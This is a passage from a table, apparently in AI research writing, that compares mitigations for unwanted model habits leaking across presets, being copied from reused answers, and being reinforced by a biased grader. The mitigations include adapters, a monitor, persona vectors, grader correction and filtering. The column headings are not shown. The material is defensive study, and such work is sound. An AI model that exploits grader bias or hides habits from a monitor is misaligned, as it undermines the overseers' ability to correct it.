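| Stored default answers (replay) | Reduce leakage in much the same way | Do not block, and may contain old tics | Do not block |
| One adapter per preset | Blocks while the base stays frozen | Does not block | Does not block if presets share the grader |
| Disposable adapter with a monitor | Removes habits the monitor can at least partly detect | Helps if the answers come from the model after the deletion | Can remove the habit despite the reward |
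| Inoculation adapter | Reduces leakage of a known tic | Reduces copying if attached during fine-tuning | Untested |
| Persona vector at run time | Blocks, because the weights don't change | Does not block | Avoids a style reward, but not other biased graders |
| Correcting the grader | Removes the incentive at its source | Leaves old answers as they are | Blocks |
| Filtering reused answers | Does not block | Blocks the tics it recognises | Helps only if the filter also covers the grader's training data |
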